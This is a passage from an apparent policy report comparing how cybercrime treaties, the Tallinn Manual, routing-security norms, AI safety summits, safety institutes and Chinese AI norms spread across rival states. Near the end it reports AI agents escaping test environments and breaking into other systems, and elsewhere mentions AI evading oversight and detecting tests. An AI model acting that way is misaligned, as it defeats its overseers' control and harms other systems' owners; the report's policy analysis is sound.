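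India's most specific objection is to Article 32(b), which lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another without that country's permission if a person with legal authority to disclose the data consents. Russia argued that a service provider could give this consent for its users' data. The treaty's committee replied that providers usually cannot, because they hold the data without owning or controlling it.

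Kovacs still sees a problem, because a government hostile to India might claim that the owner of a computer in India had agreed to a search, and it would have no duty to tell the Indian police. The committee wrote its guidance on the assumption that members trust one another. If India had joined, it could have vetoed new invitations, which need every party's consent, but it would have had to accept the existing members. Samuel (2019), writing for an Indian defence institute, also cited the loss of sovereignty as a reason to stay out, and found no evidence that membership had made criminal cases quicker to resolve.

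India voted for the UN negotiations and took part in them, but did not sign the resulting treaty in Hanoi. The Mainstream, an Indian weekly, says negotiators had rejected India's proposals on keeping control of citizens' data. On 14 September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Brics backed UN cybercrime treaty at Delhi summit* (2026) was still explaining why India had not signed a treaty it had spent five years negotiating. India signed eleven days later. Business Standard's *Jaishankar signs UN cybercrime convention, meets Russia's Lavrov at UNGA* (2026) reports that India's foreign minister said the treaty strengthened international cooperation. The text had not changed in the meantime, so neither its wording nor its authorship can explain the timing.

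The Hanoi convention met two of India's objections, because India helped to write it and it has no equivalent of Article 32(b). India's signature therefore doesn't show which objection was the important one, though comparing India with other countries helps a little.

| State | Helped to draft Budapest | Party to Budapest | Signed Hanoi by end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
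| Japan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes | No, signed only | Yes |
| Russia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand | No | Yes | No |
| India | No | No | Yes |

Three of the five drafters in this table joined the Budapest convention, and so did two of the three states that had no part in the drafting. These are prominent cases rather than a fair sample, but they suggest that helping to draft a treaty is neither necessary nor sufficient for joining it. Russia helped to prepare the convention between 1997 and 2001, and agreed to the principle behind Article 32 at a 1999 meeting in Moscow, yet it never signed. Brazil made the same complaint as India about a Western-biased text that it had not helped to write, but it began joining in December 2019, according to EU Cyber Direct, a European research project.

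### Copying a treaty without joining it

Far more countries have drawn on the Budapest convention than have joined it. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that 134 states had criminal laws largely aligned with the treaty by December 2025. The treaty has 82 parties, so at least 52 states have similar offences in their laws without being members. The Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* reports that over 164 countries have used the treaty as a guideline, checklist or model law.

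The Council promotes the treaty and has an interest in a large total, and some of these laws may resemble the treaty for other reasons. Still, the gap is too large to ignore. It is the reverse of decoupling, since these countries have changed their laws without formally adopting the norm. A foreign name seems to be less of an obstacle when a government can quietly copy the text than when it must sign and accept new duties to other members. Counting signatories could therefore miss much of an AI norm's uptake.

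Even friendly states are slower to adopt duties to other members. In 2022 the Council opened for signature a Second Protocol to the Budapest convention, which gives investigators new ways to obtain electronic evidence across borders. By June 2026, 52 of the 82 parties had signed it, but only Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia had ratified it, one short of the five needed to bring it into force. The protocol has the same host and brand as the main treaty but imposes deeper obligations. Its slow ratification fits Downs and colleagues' argument that states prefer agreements that require little of them, although ratification always takes time.

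The Hanoi convention could still change. When the General Assembly adopted the convention, it provided for talks on a supplementary protocol that could add offences, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe the proposals. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Russia's longer list includes extremism, offences involving historical content and new electronic surveillance powers. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want states to establish first that existing law leaves a gap.

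In January 2026 governments failed to agree on whether campaigners and other outsiders can help oversee the treaty by taking part in its conference of members, and the question was still open in November. Renegotiation gave more governments a part in writing the rules, and they keep a say in later versions even if they lost the argument the first time.

### The Tallinn Manual

The Tallinn Manual sets out a group of experts' views on how existing international law applies to cyber operations, including when a cyberattack counts as a use of force and how the victim may lawfully respond. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn, Estonia, commissioned it in 2009. NATO accredits the centre, but participating countries fund and run it, and the experts wrote in a personal capacity. Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, led about twenty of them, all from Western countries.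 The first edition, with 95 rules, came out in 2013.

Many people called it NATO's manual anyway. Russian officials criticised it as a step towards legitimising war in cyberspace.

For the second edition, the centre kept the name and the director but brought in experts from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus. The Dutch foreign ministry also organised the Hague Process, a series of meetings at which delegations from about 50 states commented unofficially on drafts. The new edition appeared in February 2017 with 154 rules, many of them on operations in peacetime.

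This was a modest form of renegotiation. The experts adopted a rule only when all of them agreed, so the newcomers could block wording they disliked. Governments could only comment and had nothing to sign. A foreign ministry that took part in the Hague Process gained some influence over the text without committing to defend it.

Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) examined how states behaved in eleven cyber incidents after the first edition of the Tallinn Manual. These included the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea, and the 2016 theft of emails from the US Democratic Party, which it blamed on Russia. The paper found that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the manual's rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty. Governments tended to treat international law as one option among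 several when they responded. After the 2016 theft, for example, President Barack Obama accused Russia of undermining "established international norms of behavior" without identifying a rule that it had broken.

The study gives little reason to think that broadening the authorship raised uptake. It cannot rule this out, because several of the incidents predate the second edition and governments had little time to use the new rules before the study appeared. Western governments were also reluctant to use the rules, even though their nationals had written most of the manual. A government that accuses a rival of breaking a specific rule accepts that the same rule limits its own hackers, regardless of who wrote it.

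Two later disputes also suggest that states objected to the Tallinn Manual's content rather than its origin. In June 2017 a UN expert group on cybersecurity failed to agree on a report, partly because Cuba and others objected to text on self-defence and countermeasures, which are among the manual's main subjects. They were concerned that such text would help turn cyberspace into a battlefield, whoever wrote it. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, rejected the manual's position that violating another state's sovereignty through a cyber operation is unlawful in itself. Britain is a NATO member and supports the Tallinn centre, so hostility to the manual's origin cannot explain its objection.

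The Tallinn Manual has influenced legal argument more than how states respond to attacks. More than thirty governments have published views on how international law applies to cyber operations, and many address the same questions as the manual, often disagreeing with its answers. The African Union adopted a common position in January 2024 that protects sovereignty more strictly than the manual does. This looks like Acharya's localization, because African governments adopted the subject and much of the vocabulary but wrote their own rule. The broader authorship of the manual's second edition may have made this easier, but so may a decade of UN discussion.

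The centre began a five-year project to produce a third edition in 2021. Schmitt and his colleagues planned to revise the rules to reflect what states had said and done since 2017, and were still working on them in 2025. Basing the text on governments' published positions may give them a better reason to use it than another round of comments would.

### Routing security

The internet consists of more than 70,000 networks, run by telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. Each network announces to neighbouring networks which addresses it can reach, and they pass this on, mostly without checking it. In February 2008 Pakistan's state telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route to the site's addresses. The announcement spread abroad, and YouTube was unavailable to much of the world for about two hours.

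Engineers have developed several protections. Route filtering rejects false announcements from neighbouring networks instead of passing them on. It works better when address holders publish which network may announce their addresses, and the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets them sign these statements cryptographically. Source address validation stops a network's users from sending traffic under a forged return address. Attackers forge these addresses to flood a victim while hiding the source.

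In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body whose meetings anyone can join, recommended source address validation in the neutrally named Best Current Practice 38. Yet *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly, Koga and colleagues, 2019) analysed tests that volunteers had run from inside networks and found that at least a quarter of those networks still let out traffic with forged source addresses. A network bears the cost of filtering this traffic, but the filtering protects potential victims elsewhere.

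In 2014 the Internet Society, an American non-profit, launched a voluntary programme called Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS) to encourage these protections. Participating operators promise to filter false routes, publish correct routing information and keep their contact details up to date. The programme also recommends source address validation. Membership reached about 1,000 operators by 2024.

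Researchers can check much of this without anyone's permission, because public monitoring stations record the routes that networks announce. *Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart, Fontugne and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent assessment. It found that in May 2022 more than 95 percent of member networks met the requirement to register their routing information, and more than 83 percent met the requirement on filtering. Members were more likely than other networks to follow the practices, though not all complied fully.

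Those are high figures for a voluntary norm, but they don't show that joining improved anyone's behaviour. Applicants have to meet the requirements before joining, so the programme attracts operators that already take security seriously. The depth of MANRS is therefore unknown. To estimate it, a researcher would need to follow the same networks before and after joining and compare them with similar networks that stayed out.

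Luckie and colleagues found that MANRS members were no more likely than other networks to have deployed source address validation. Members did do better on the practices that outsiders could easily check. A missing route registration is visible from anywhere, but someone has to run a test inside a network to discover that it lets forged traffic out. Visibility may not be the whole reason for the difference, since the programme only recommends source address validation but requires the other practices. The finding is still relevant to the design of AI norms, because outsiders can read a developer's published safety framework but seldom see its tests.

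*Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik, Luckie and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with operators whose networks allowed traffic with forged source addresses. The researchers varied the wording of notifications and the channels that delivered them, then retested the networks. None of the notifications significantly increased deployment of source address validation compared with sending nothing. Earlier studies without random assignment had been more encouraging, which is a reason for caution about the rest of the evidence on labels.

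RPKI has spread much further than MANRS membership. By May 2024 address holders had signed records for more than half of the routes in IPv4, the older and still dominant version of the internet's addressing system. Large carriers had given them a reason to keep these records accurate. In 2019, for example, AT&T began rejecting routes from other large networks that contradicted the signed records. ISO 9000 spread through similar pressure from buyers.

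Origin is a political issue even for this technical system. Networks get their certificates from one of five regional registries, and Russian networks depend on one in Amsterdam that has to obey Dutch courts and European sanctions. As with Acharya's norm subsidiarity, the worry is about who controls the system, regardless of what it is called.

### Which case isolates the label

Of these cases, routing security best isolates the effect of a label. The technical practices are the same for MANRS members and other networks, so researchers can compare the two groups' measured behaviour instead of relying on signatures. The randomised trial isolates the effect further because it assigned messages to operators at random.

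In the other two cases, too much changed at once to isolate the effect of origin. The Hanoi convention differs from the Budapest convention in its authors, offences, admission rules and terms on data access. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual kept its name but had more authors and many more rules.

The routing case is limited because MANRS's label is a membership badge and never belonged to a rival government. It can show whether a badge changes behaviour, but not whether Chinese operators would have responded differently to one from the American government. In January 2024 the Internet Society handed the programme's administration to the Global Cyber Alliance. Researchers could compare members' compliance before and after the handover, but this would reveal little about the effect of national origin because both organisations are American non-profits.

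## International AI safety agreements and institutes

On 22 May 2019 the OECD adopted the first AI standard agreed between governments. Eighteen days later the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China and Russia, published nearly the same principles under its own name. Norms are rarely rebranded with so little change to their text. The summits and institutes that followed mostly changed both the branding and the text.

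### The OECD principles and the G20 copy

More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities helped prepare the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It contains five principles for anyone who runs an AI system, on matters such as transparency and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. The G20 (2019) copied all ten and changed little except spelling and punctuation. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia therefore accepted the clause on respect for "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", which the G20 kept.

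The G20 made its real changes in the text around the principles.

| Part of the OECD text | In the G20 version |
|---|---|
| Five principles | Kept, and the G20 "supports" them |
| Five recommendations to governments | Kept, but the G20 only "takes note" of them |
| Call on governments to "promote and implement" the principles | Dropped |
| Definitions of "AI system" and four other terms | Dropped |
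| Monitoring, with a report within five years | Dropped |

Neither the OECD's recommendation on AI nor the G20's AI principles are binding. But the OECD expects governments that adhere to a recommendation to do their utmost to carry it out, and members that don't intend to do so usually abstain. G20 ministers said only that the principles would guide them.

By 2020, 44 governments had adhered to the OECD's AI principles. China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa had not, but they supported the G20 version. China and Russia have never adhered to the OECD principles, although non-members can. The content probably did not keep them out, since they accepted a sentence about democratic values in the G20 version. They may have preferred a forum where they had a seat, or a text they would not be asked to report on. The G20 offered both, so this case cannot separate the two effects.

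The G20's copy of the OECD principles is also out of date. In 2024 the OECD added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or shut down AI systems that risk causing undue harm, and it extended the text to cover deliberate misuse. The G20's 2019 annex contains neither change and has no procedure for revision. The definitions that the G20 left out have spread widely. The OECD says that its definition of an AI system is used by the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations. Much as with the Budapest convention, lawmakers copied the part they could use without joining anything.

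The governments that adhere to the OECD recommendation monitor its implementation themselves. In 2024, a committee of their officials concluded that adherents were implementing it. The revised text requires the next report by 2029 and at least one every ten years after that, which is infrequent for a technology that changes within months.

### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and each host produced a new text. The table compares the four texts, using the ministers' statement for Seoul. The European Union endorsed all four.

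| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries endorsing | 28 | 27 | 58 | 87 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses of the word "safety" | 12 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Gravest danger named | "Catastrophic" harm from the most capable models | Help with biological or chemical weapons; AI evading human oversight | Threats to the integrity of information | None |
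| On testing | Developers should test for safety | Governments should promote outside evaluations | Notes earlier voluntary commitments | Recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is evidence against the view that rivals can agree only on bland words. China signed it even though the host was a close American ally, the meeting had "safety" in its name, and the text spoke plainly of catastrophe. However, the text left each country free to make its own policies "based on national circumstances", so signing committed countries to little.

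Six months later, ministers in Seoul went further by accepting a role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks, in the texts reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They also planned to work out the thresholds at which a risk becomes severe, and hoped to have proposals for the Paris summit. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join their statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

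A separate declaration by leaders in Seoul promised to protect "democratic values". That phrase is unlikely to explain China's absence, because China had accepted it in the G20 principles and the ministers' statement doesn't contain it. More likely reasons are the greater depth of the Seoul text and the make-up of the leaders' group, which was ten countries and the European Union, all American allies or partners. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did not rule out taking part in future, and China later signed the Paris summit's statement.

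The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shifted the focus to jobs, energy and access to technology. Three of its four uses of "safety" are in one short paragraph commending the earlier summits. The statement does not mention thresholds, on which ministers had wanted proposals for the Paris summit.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement, Business Standard (2025) reported. Britain's government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, used the summit to attack heavy regulation. Britain thus wanted more than the text offered, while the United States was suspicious of international rules in general. Both had signed stronger safety language nine months earlier, yet the softer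 wording did not persuade them to sign. The change of American administration three weeks before the summit probably explains the American reversal better than the wording does.

The New Delhi Declaration drew wide support. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsing countries and organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later reported 91. They included Iran and Israel, as well as Russia and Ukraine. India's government said it had delayed the text by a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

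The wording of the text endorsed at the AI Impact Summit (2026) shows how the organisers won support for it. It uses "secure, trustworthy and robust" where earlier hosts wrote "safe". "Voluntary" appears ten times, and the endorsers "take note" of seven charters, platforms, playbooks and other initiatives, the same weak verb that Iran wanted for the Tianjin guidelines. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the AFP news agency that America's signature showed that the industry approved of the agenda.

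The 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration make up 45 percent of the UN's members, well above the one third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point. But the declaration contains no steps for a state to take on dangerous AI models.

Four meetings are too few for a firm conclusion, and governments changed between them. But a neutral name and soft wording were not enough to bring in both critical states in Paris, and Bletchley brought in both without them. The depth of the commitments fits the pattern in Seoul and New Delhi better. China did not sign Seoul's text, which was the most specific, while New Delhi's, the least substantive, kept everyone.

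### What became of the companies' promises

The strictest text from the Seoul summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which only companies signed. On the summit's first day, the UK government announced that 16 developers had signed, including Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi. The commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written. The practices of American and British companies thus reached Chinese and Emirati companies as the product of a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted.

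According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the signatories promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds for intolerable ones and explain what they would do if a model reached those thresholds. In the extreme case, they would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025.

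By November 2025, twenty companies had signed, but eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had published nothing that counted towards meeting the commitments. METR lists only six such companies, probably because it treats IBM and Samsung separately. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. By either count, at least 30 percent of the signatories had only endorsed the commitments in words. Some Chinese developers had meanwhile signed a separate set of commitments in China.

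The frameworks that did appear are thin. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would have scored 54 percent. Many commitments were too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept them. The sample includes the American developers who invented the practice, so the low scores are not evidence that it weakened as it spread.

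Some companies have also retreated from their own safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics cited this in a public statement nine months later, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks cannot be controlled. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic reverse changes it made in the February version of its policy, though it also rates the policy as comparatively detailed.

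The Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to corporate policies, found in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies tend not to keep commitments that would delay a release. It lists OpenAI's launch of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as a case of evading the rules. The group is a critic of the companies, and its examples are not a random sample. But its main complaint, that the companies write the standards and then judge whether they have met them, is hard to dispute.

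### Institutes that dropped the word

At Seoul, ten countries and the European Union also agreed to link their government AI safety institutes. The UK government listed the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began work in San Francisco that November with ten members. Kenya had joined, but Germany and Italy had not. Within about a year, the UK institute, the US institute and the network had all removed "safety" from their names.

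| Body | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, three days after refusing to sign the Paris AI Action Summit's declaration. The government said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal uses of AI. The institute kept testing AI models for dangerous abilities and expanded some of its work on safety in the narrow sense. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping AI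 systems under human control.

The American change was more substantial. The Commerce Department told the new centre to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, help the United States dominate international AI standards and assess rival countries' AI systems. The centre's first large published evaluation of a rival country's systems, in September 2025, found models from China's DeepSeek less secure than American ones. But the centre kept its predecessor's voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and continued testing their systems with the British institute.

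The new national names are hardly more neutral than the old ones. A Chinese official has at least as much reason to be wary of a security institute, or of a centre ordered to secure American dominance, as of a safety institute. Britain and the United States renamed their institutes mainly for domestic audiences. Only the network's new name sounds like neutral best practice, and the network had the same ten members when it adopted that name as when it began work. China has never been a member. Japan and South Korea, which are members, still call their own bodies safety institutes.

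Renaming the network may have helped to keep the United States, its most important member, rather than to attract new ones. The American administration that took office in 2025 disliked the phrase "AI safety" and might have left a network that still used it. A count of new members would miss this benefit, and what would have happened without the change cannot be observed.

The network has done joint technical work under both names. Bucknall and colleagues describe an early trial in which members tested models with software that Britain and Singapore had each built. But the network has no power over developers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which such a network would oversee audits and could halt development of a model with unacceptable risks. Members have since chosen a name that refers to measurement, which suggests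 that they see their task more narrowly.

### A scientific text from Singapore

Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and its government set out to host a discussion that neither would boycott. In April 2025 it brought researchers together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They met again in May 2026, and that July Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the second *Singapore Consensus*, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers who warn about AI risk, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from Chinese institutions. Staff of Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance contributed, as did staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

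This text kept the word "safety" and much else that the summits had dropped. It covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that resist human control. It calls for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and for studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities. The 2026 edition has a companion report on AI agents (systems that act on their own), with ten principles such as recording what an agent does and being able to interrupt it. The neutral host and scientific language evidently did not force the contributors to weaken the content.

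They did have to ask for less. The document describes itself as a research agenda, "not a policy document", so a company could agree with every line and change nothing. It argues that sharing such an agenda benefits everyone, with little or no competitive disadvantage. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not help enough unless developers have reasons to use them.

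People from the British, South Korean and Japanese institutes and the EU's AI Office contributed, as did two from a think tank under China's industry ministry. The list of contributors has nobody from the American centre or elsewhere in the US government, but scientists from American companies and universities were well represented.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The United Nations has the broadest membership of any forum that could host AI safety agreements. In August 2025 its General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both cover only non-military uses of AI. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. It publishes a yearly report that may inform policy but may not prescribe it. Governments and other participants were to meet for the dialogue in Geneva in July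 2026 and in New York in 2027.

No state objected to the UN General Assembly resolution that created the AI panel and dialogue. In February 2026, however, the Assembly had to vote on the panel's members and approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. American diplomats thought the panel exceeded the UN's proper role. The Paris statement, which the United States had refused to sign, committed its signatories to the panel and the dialogue. The New Delhi declaration, which the United States endorsed in February 2026, does not mention the UN.

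Almost every country belongs to the UN, but choosing it to host AI governance can still come to look like favouring one side. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, written by experts convened by China's World Internet Conference with a co-leader from Cambridge, calls for a global system centred on the UN and criticises technology export controls. China has reason to prefer the UN because poorer countries have most of the votes there. American officials know this, so the UN's name does not reassure them as it did the students and teachers in Islamabad.

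### Why protocols divide rivals more than research does

Bucknall and colleagues offer an explanation of why governments disagree over declarations while their scientists write joint reports. They compare four areas in which rivals might cooperate: verifying claims about AI, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. For each, they ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or create opportunities for sabotage.

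Protocols do well on all four counts because they record what every party already knows. But unlike pure research, a protocol also prescribes how companies or states should behave, so it "could be more politicised" than the other areas. States and companies have long used standards bodies to promote their own interests. The paper cites, for example, world trade rules that require countries to use international standards where they exist. Chinese actors have used this requirement to impose on foreign companies in China some telecommunications standards that they had largely pushed through themselves. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception. They suggest phrasing protocols in terms of outcomes rather than actions, so that each country could choose its own methods.

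China's choices in May 2024 support the distinction between assessing AI risks and agreeing on how governments should respond. It was one of about 30 countries that contributed to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, but it did not join the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit that week. Both documents dealt with severe risks from the same models, but only the statement set out what governments should do about them.

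The paper treats verification research and protocols as the two easier areas. Confirming a claim reveals less than discovering something new. For example, two rivals could develop a way to prove how much computing power a training run used without either learning how to build a better model. But inspectors might learn how a data centre is guarded, and a partner could hide a flaw in the shared tools that would let it fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce the second danger.

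Accepting inspections is much harder than developing the tools for them. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests, but their governments then had to decide whether to let the other side use them. The AI safety institutes have not begun developing verification tools for AI with China.

### Who checks

Almost none of these norms has an outside check that its adopters cannot refuse.

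| Norm | Who checks | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | A committee of governments | Report to the OECD's council |
| G20 principles and summit declarations | Nobody | Nothing |
| Company safety frameworks | Mostly the company; outside groups score what it publishes | Publish the scores |
| British and American testing | Government institutes | Test what companies agree to share |
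| Singapore Consensus | Nobody, as it contains no commitments | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Demand access, restrict sales and impose fines |

Even a willing company cannot yet prove that its model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute has said evaluations cannot act as a certificate of safety. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter the results, and no tester can foresee every way that a model might cause harm. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no use to a weapon maker, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. An outside check would therefore be better at confirming that a company ran the tests it promised than that the public is safe.

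The EU's AI Act is the main exception to the lack of enforcement. From a Californian point of view, it also has the most conspicuous foreign origin of any norm in the table, and nobody relabelled it as neutral best practice. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, wherever the training took place. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

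American companies responded as the Brussels effect predicts. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached. Meta had publicly refused to sign the EU's code of practice, but the code is only one way of complying, so Meta still had to prepare for the law.

American state laws pushed the companies in the same direction, so the EU was only partly responsible for the change. The change was also modest. Laws can get companies to publish frameworks more easily than they can ensure the frameworks are good, and the institute judged that the new ones still have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

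Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act, the only norm discussed here with a strong inspector, would not apply to testing inside laboratories, where some of the worst accidents may happen.

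### The United States and China in 2026

None of these texts binds the United States or China, the two countries that build the most capable models, and in 2026 their governments began to deal with each other directly on AI. They had a small precedent from November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting.

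After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should stay "always under human control".

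The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Such a promise would be much broader than the one on nuclear weapons, since armies use AI to choose targets, plan supplies and read intelligence far more often than leaders consider a nuclear launch.

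An unwritten understanding avoids most of the disputes that slowed the other norms, because neither side has to accept the other's draft or argue over a title, host or verb. Each government can also describe the agreement to its public in its own words. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone approved the system months earlier. Without a text, American and Chinese officers have no agreed answer, and an inspector would not know what to look for.

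## Chinese versions of AI safety norms

China has its own versions of most of the best-known AI safety norms, including company commitments, a national risk framework and a counterpart to the government safety institutes. The texts are usually available in English as well as Chinese, so readers can compare them with the foreign texts to see what was kept, dropped and added. This comparison allows a detailed test of Acharya's idea of localization.

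### One word for safety and security

English speakers often distinguish safety, which is about accidents, from security, which is about attackers. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, as do single words in German and Spanish, so Chinese institutions have to choose between the two whenever they translate a document into English.

English translations of 安全 (*anquan*) vary between "safety" and "security". The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses "safety" in the title and "security" in the name of the standards body that issued it, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. The English text of the Chinese companies' commitments, reproduced in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) by the Chinese technology site ITHome, uses "security and safety". Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing about AI in his newsletter ChinAI, uses "safety/security".

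Chinese writers can use *anquan* (safety or security) in several senses in one sentence. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI governance from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, compares AI *anquan* with network *anquan* and data *anquan*. A translator would probably write "AI safety", "network security" and "data security", and an English reader would not notice that the report treats all three as kinds of the same thing.

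The word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", makes agreement easier. An official worried about banned speech and a scientist worried about losing control of AI can support the same document on AI *anquan* without persuading each other. But they may expect different things from it. When a Chinese company promises *anquan* testing, a foreign reader may imagine a test of whether the model can help make pathogens, while a Chinese regulator may expect a test of whether it criticises the Communist Party. Distinctions made in English can also be lost in Chinese. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a Chinese translator could have left the name unchanged.

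### Four Western essays in Chinese

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes the closest study of how Chinese writers handle foreign ideas about AI risk. Its author, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays, all of which predict that AI will surpass humans within a few years.

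| Essay | Subject | Chinese sources |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | How the United States could keep its lead with an AI Manhattan Project | 13 |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | How states might deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A scenario of an American-Chinese race | More than 20 |
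| *The Adolescence of Technology* (Dario Amodei) | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | More than 20 |

Of the 61 sources, 85 percent took no position on the essays' arguments. Only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. Those that did usually mentioned it in passing. Coverage of each of the two most popular essays probably reached over a million readers.

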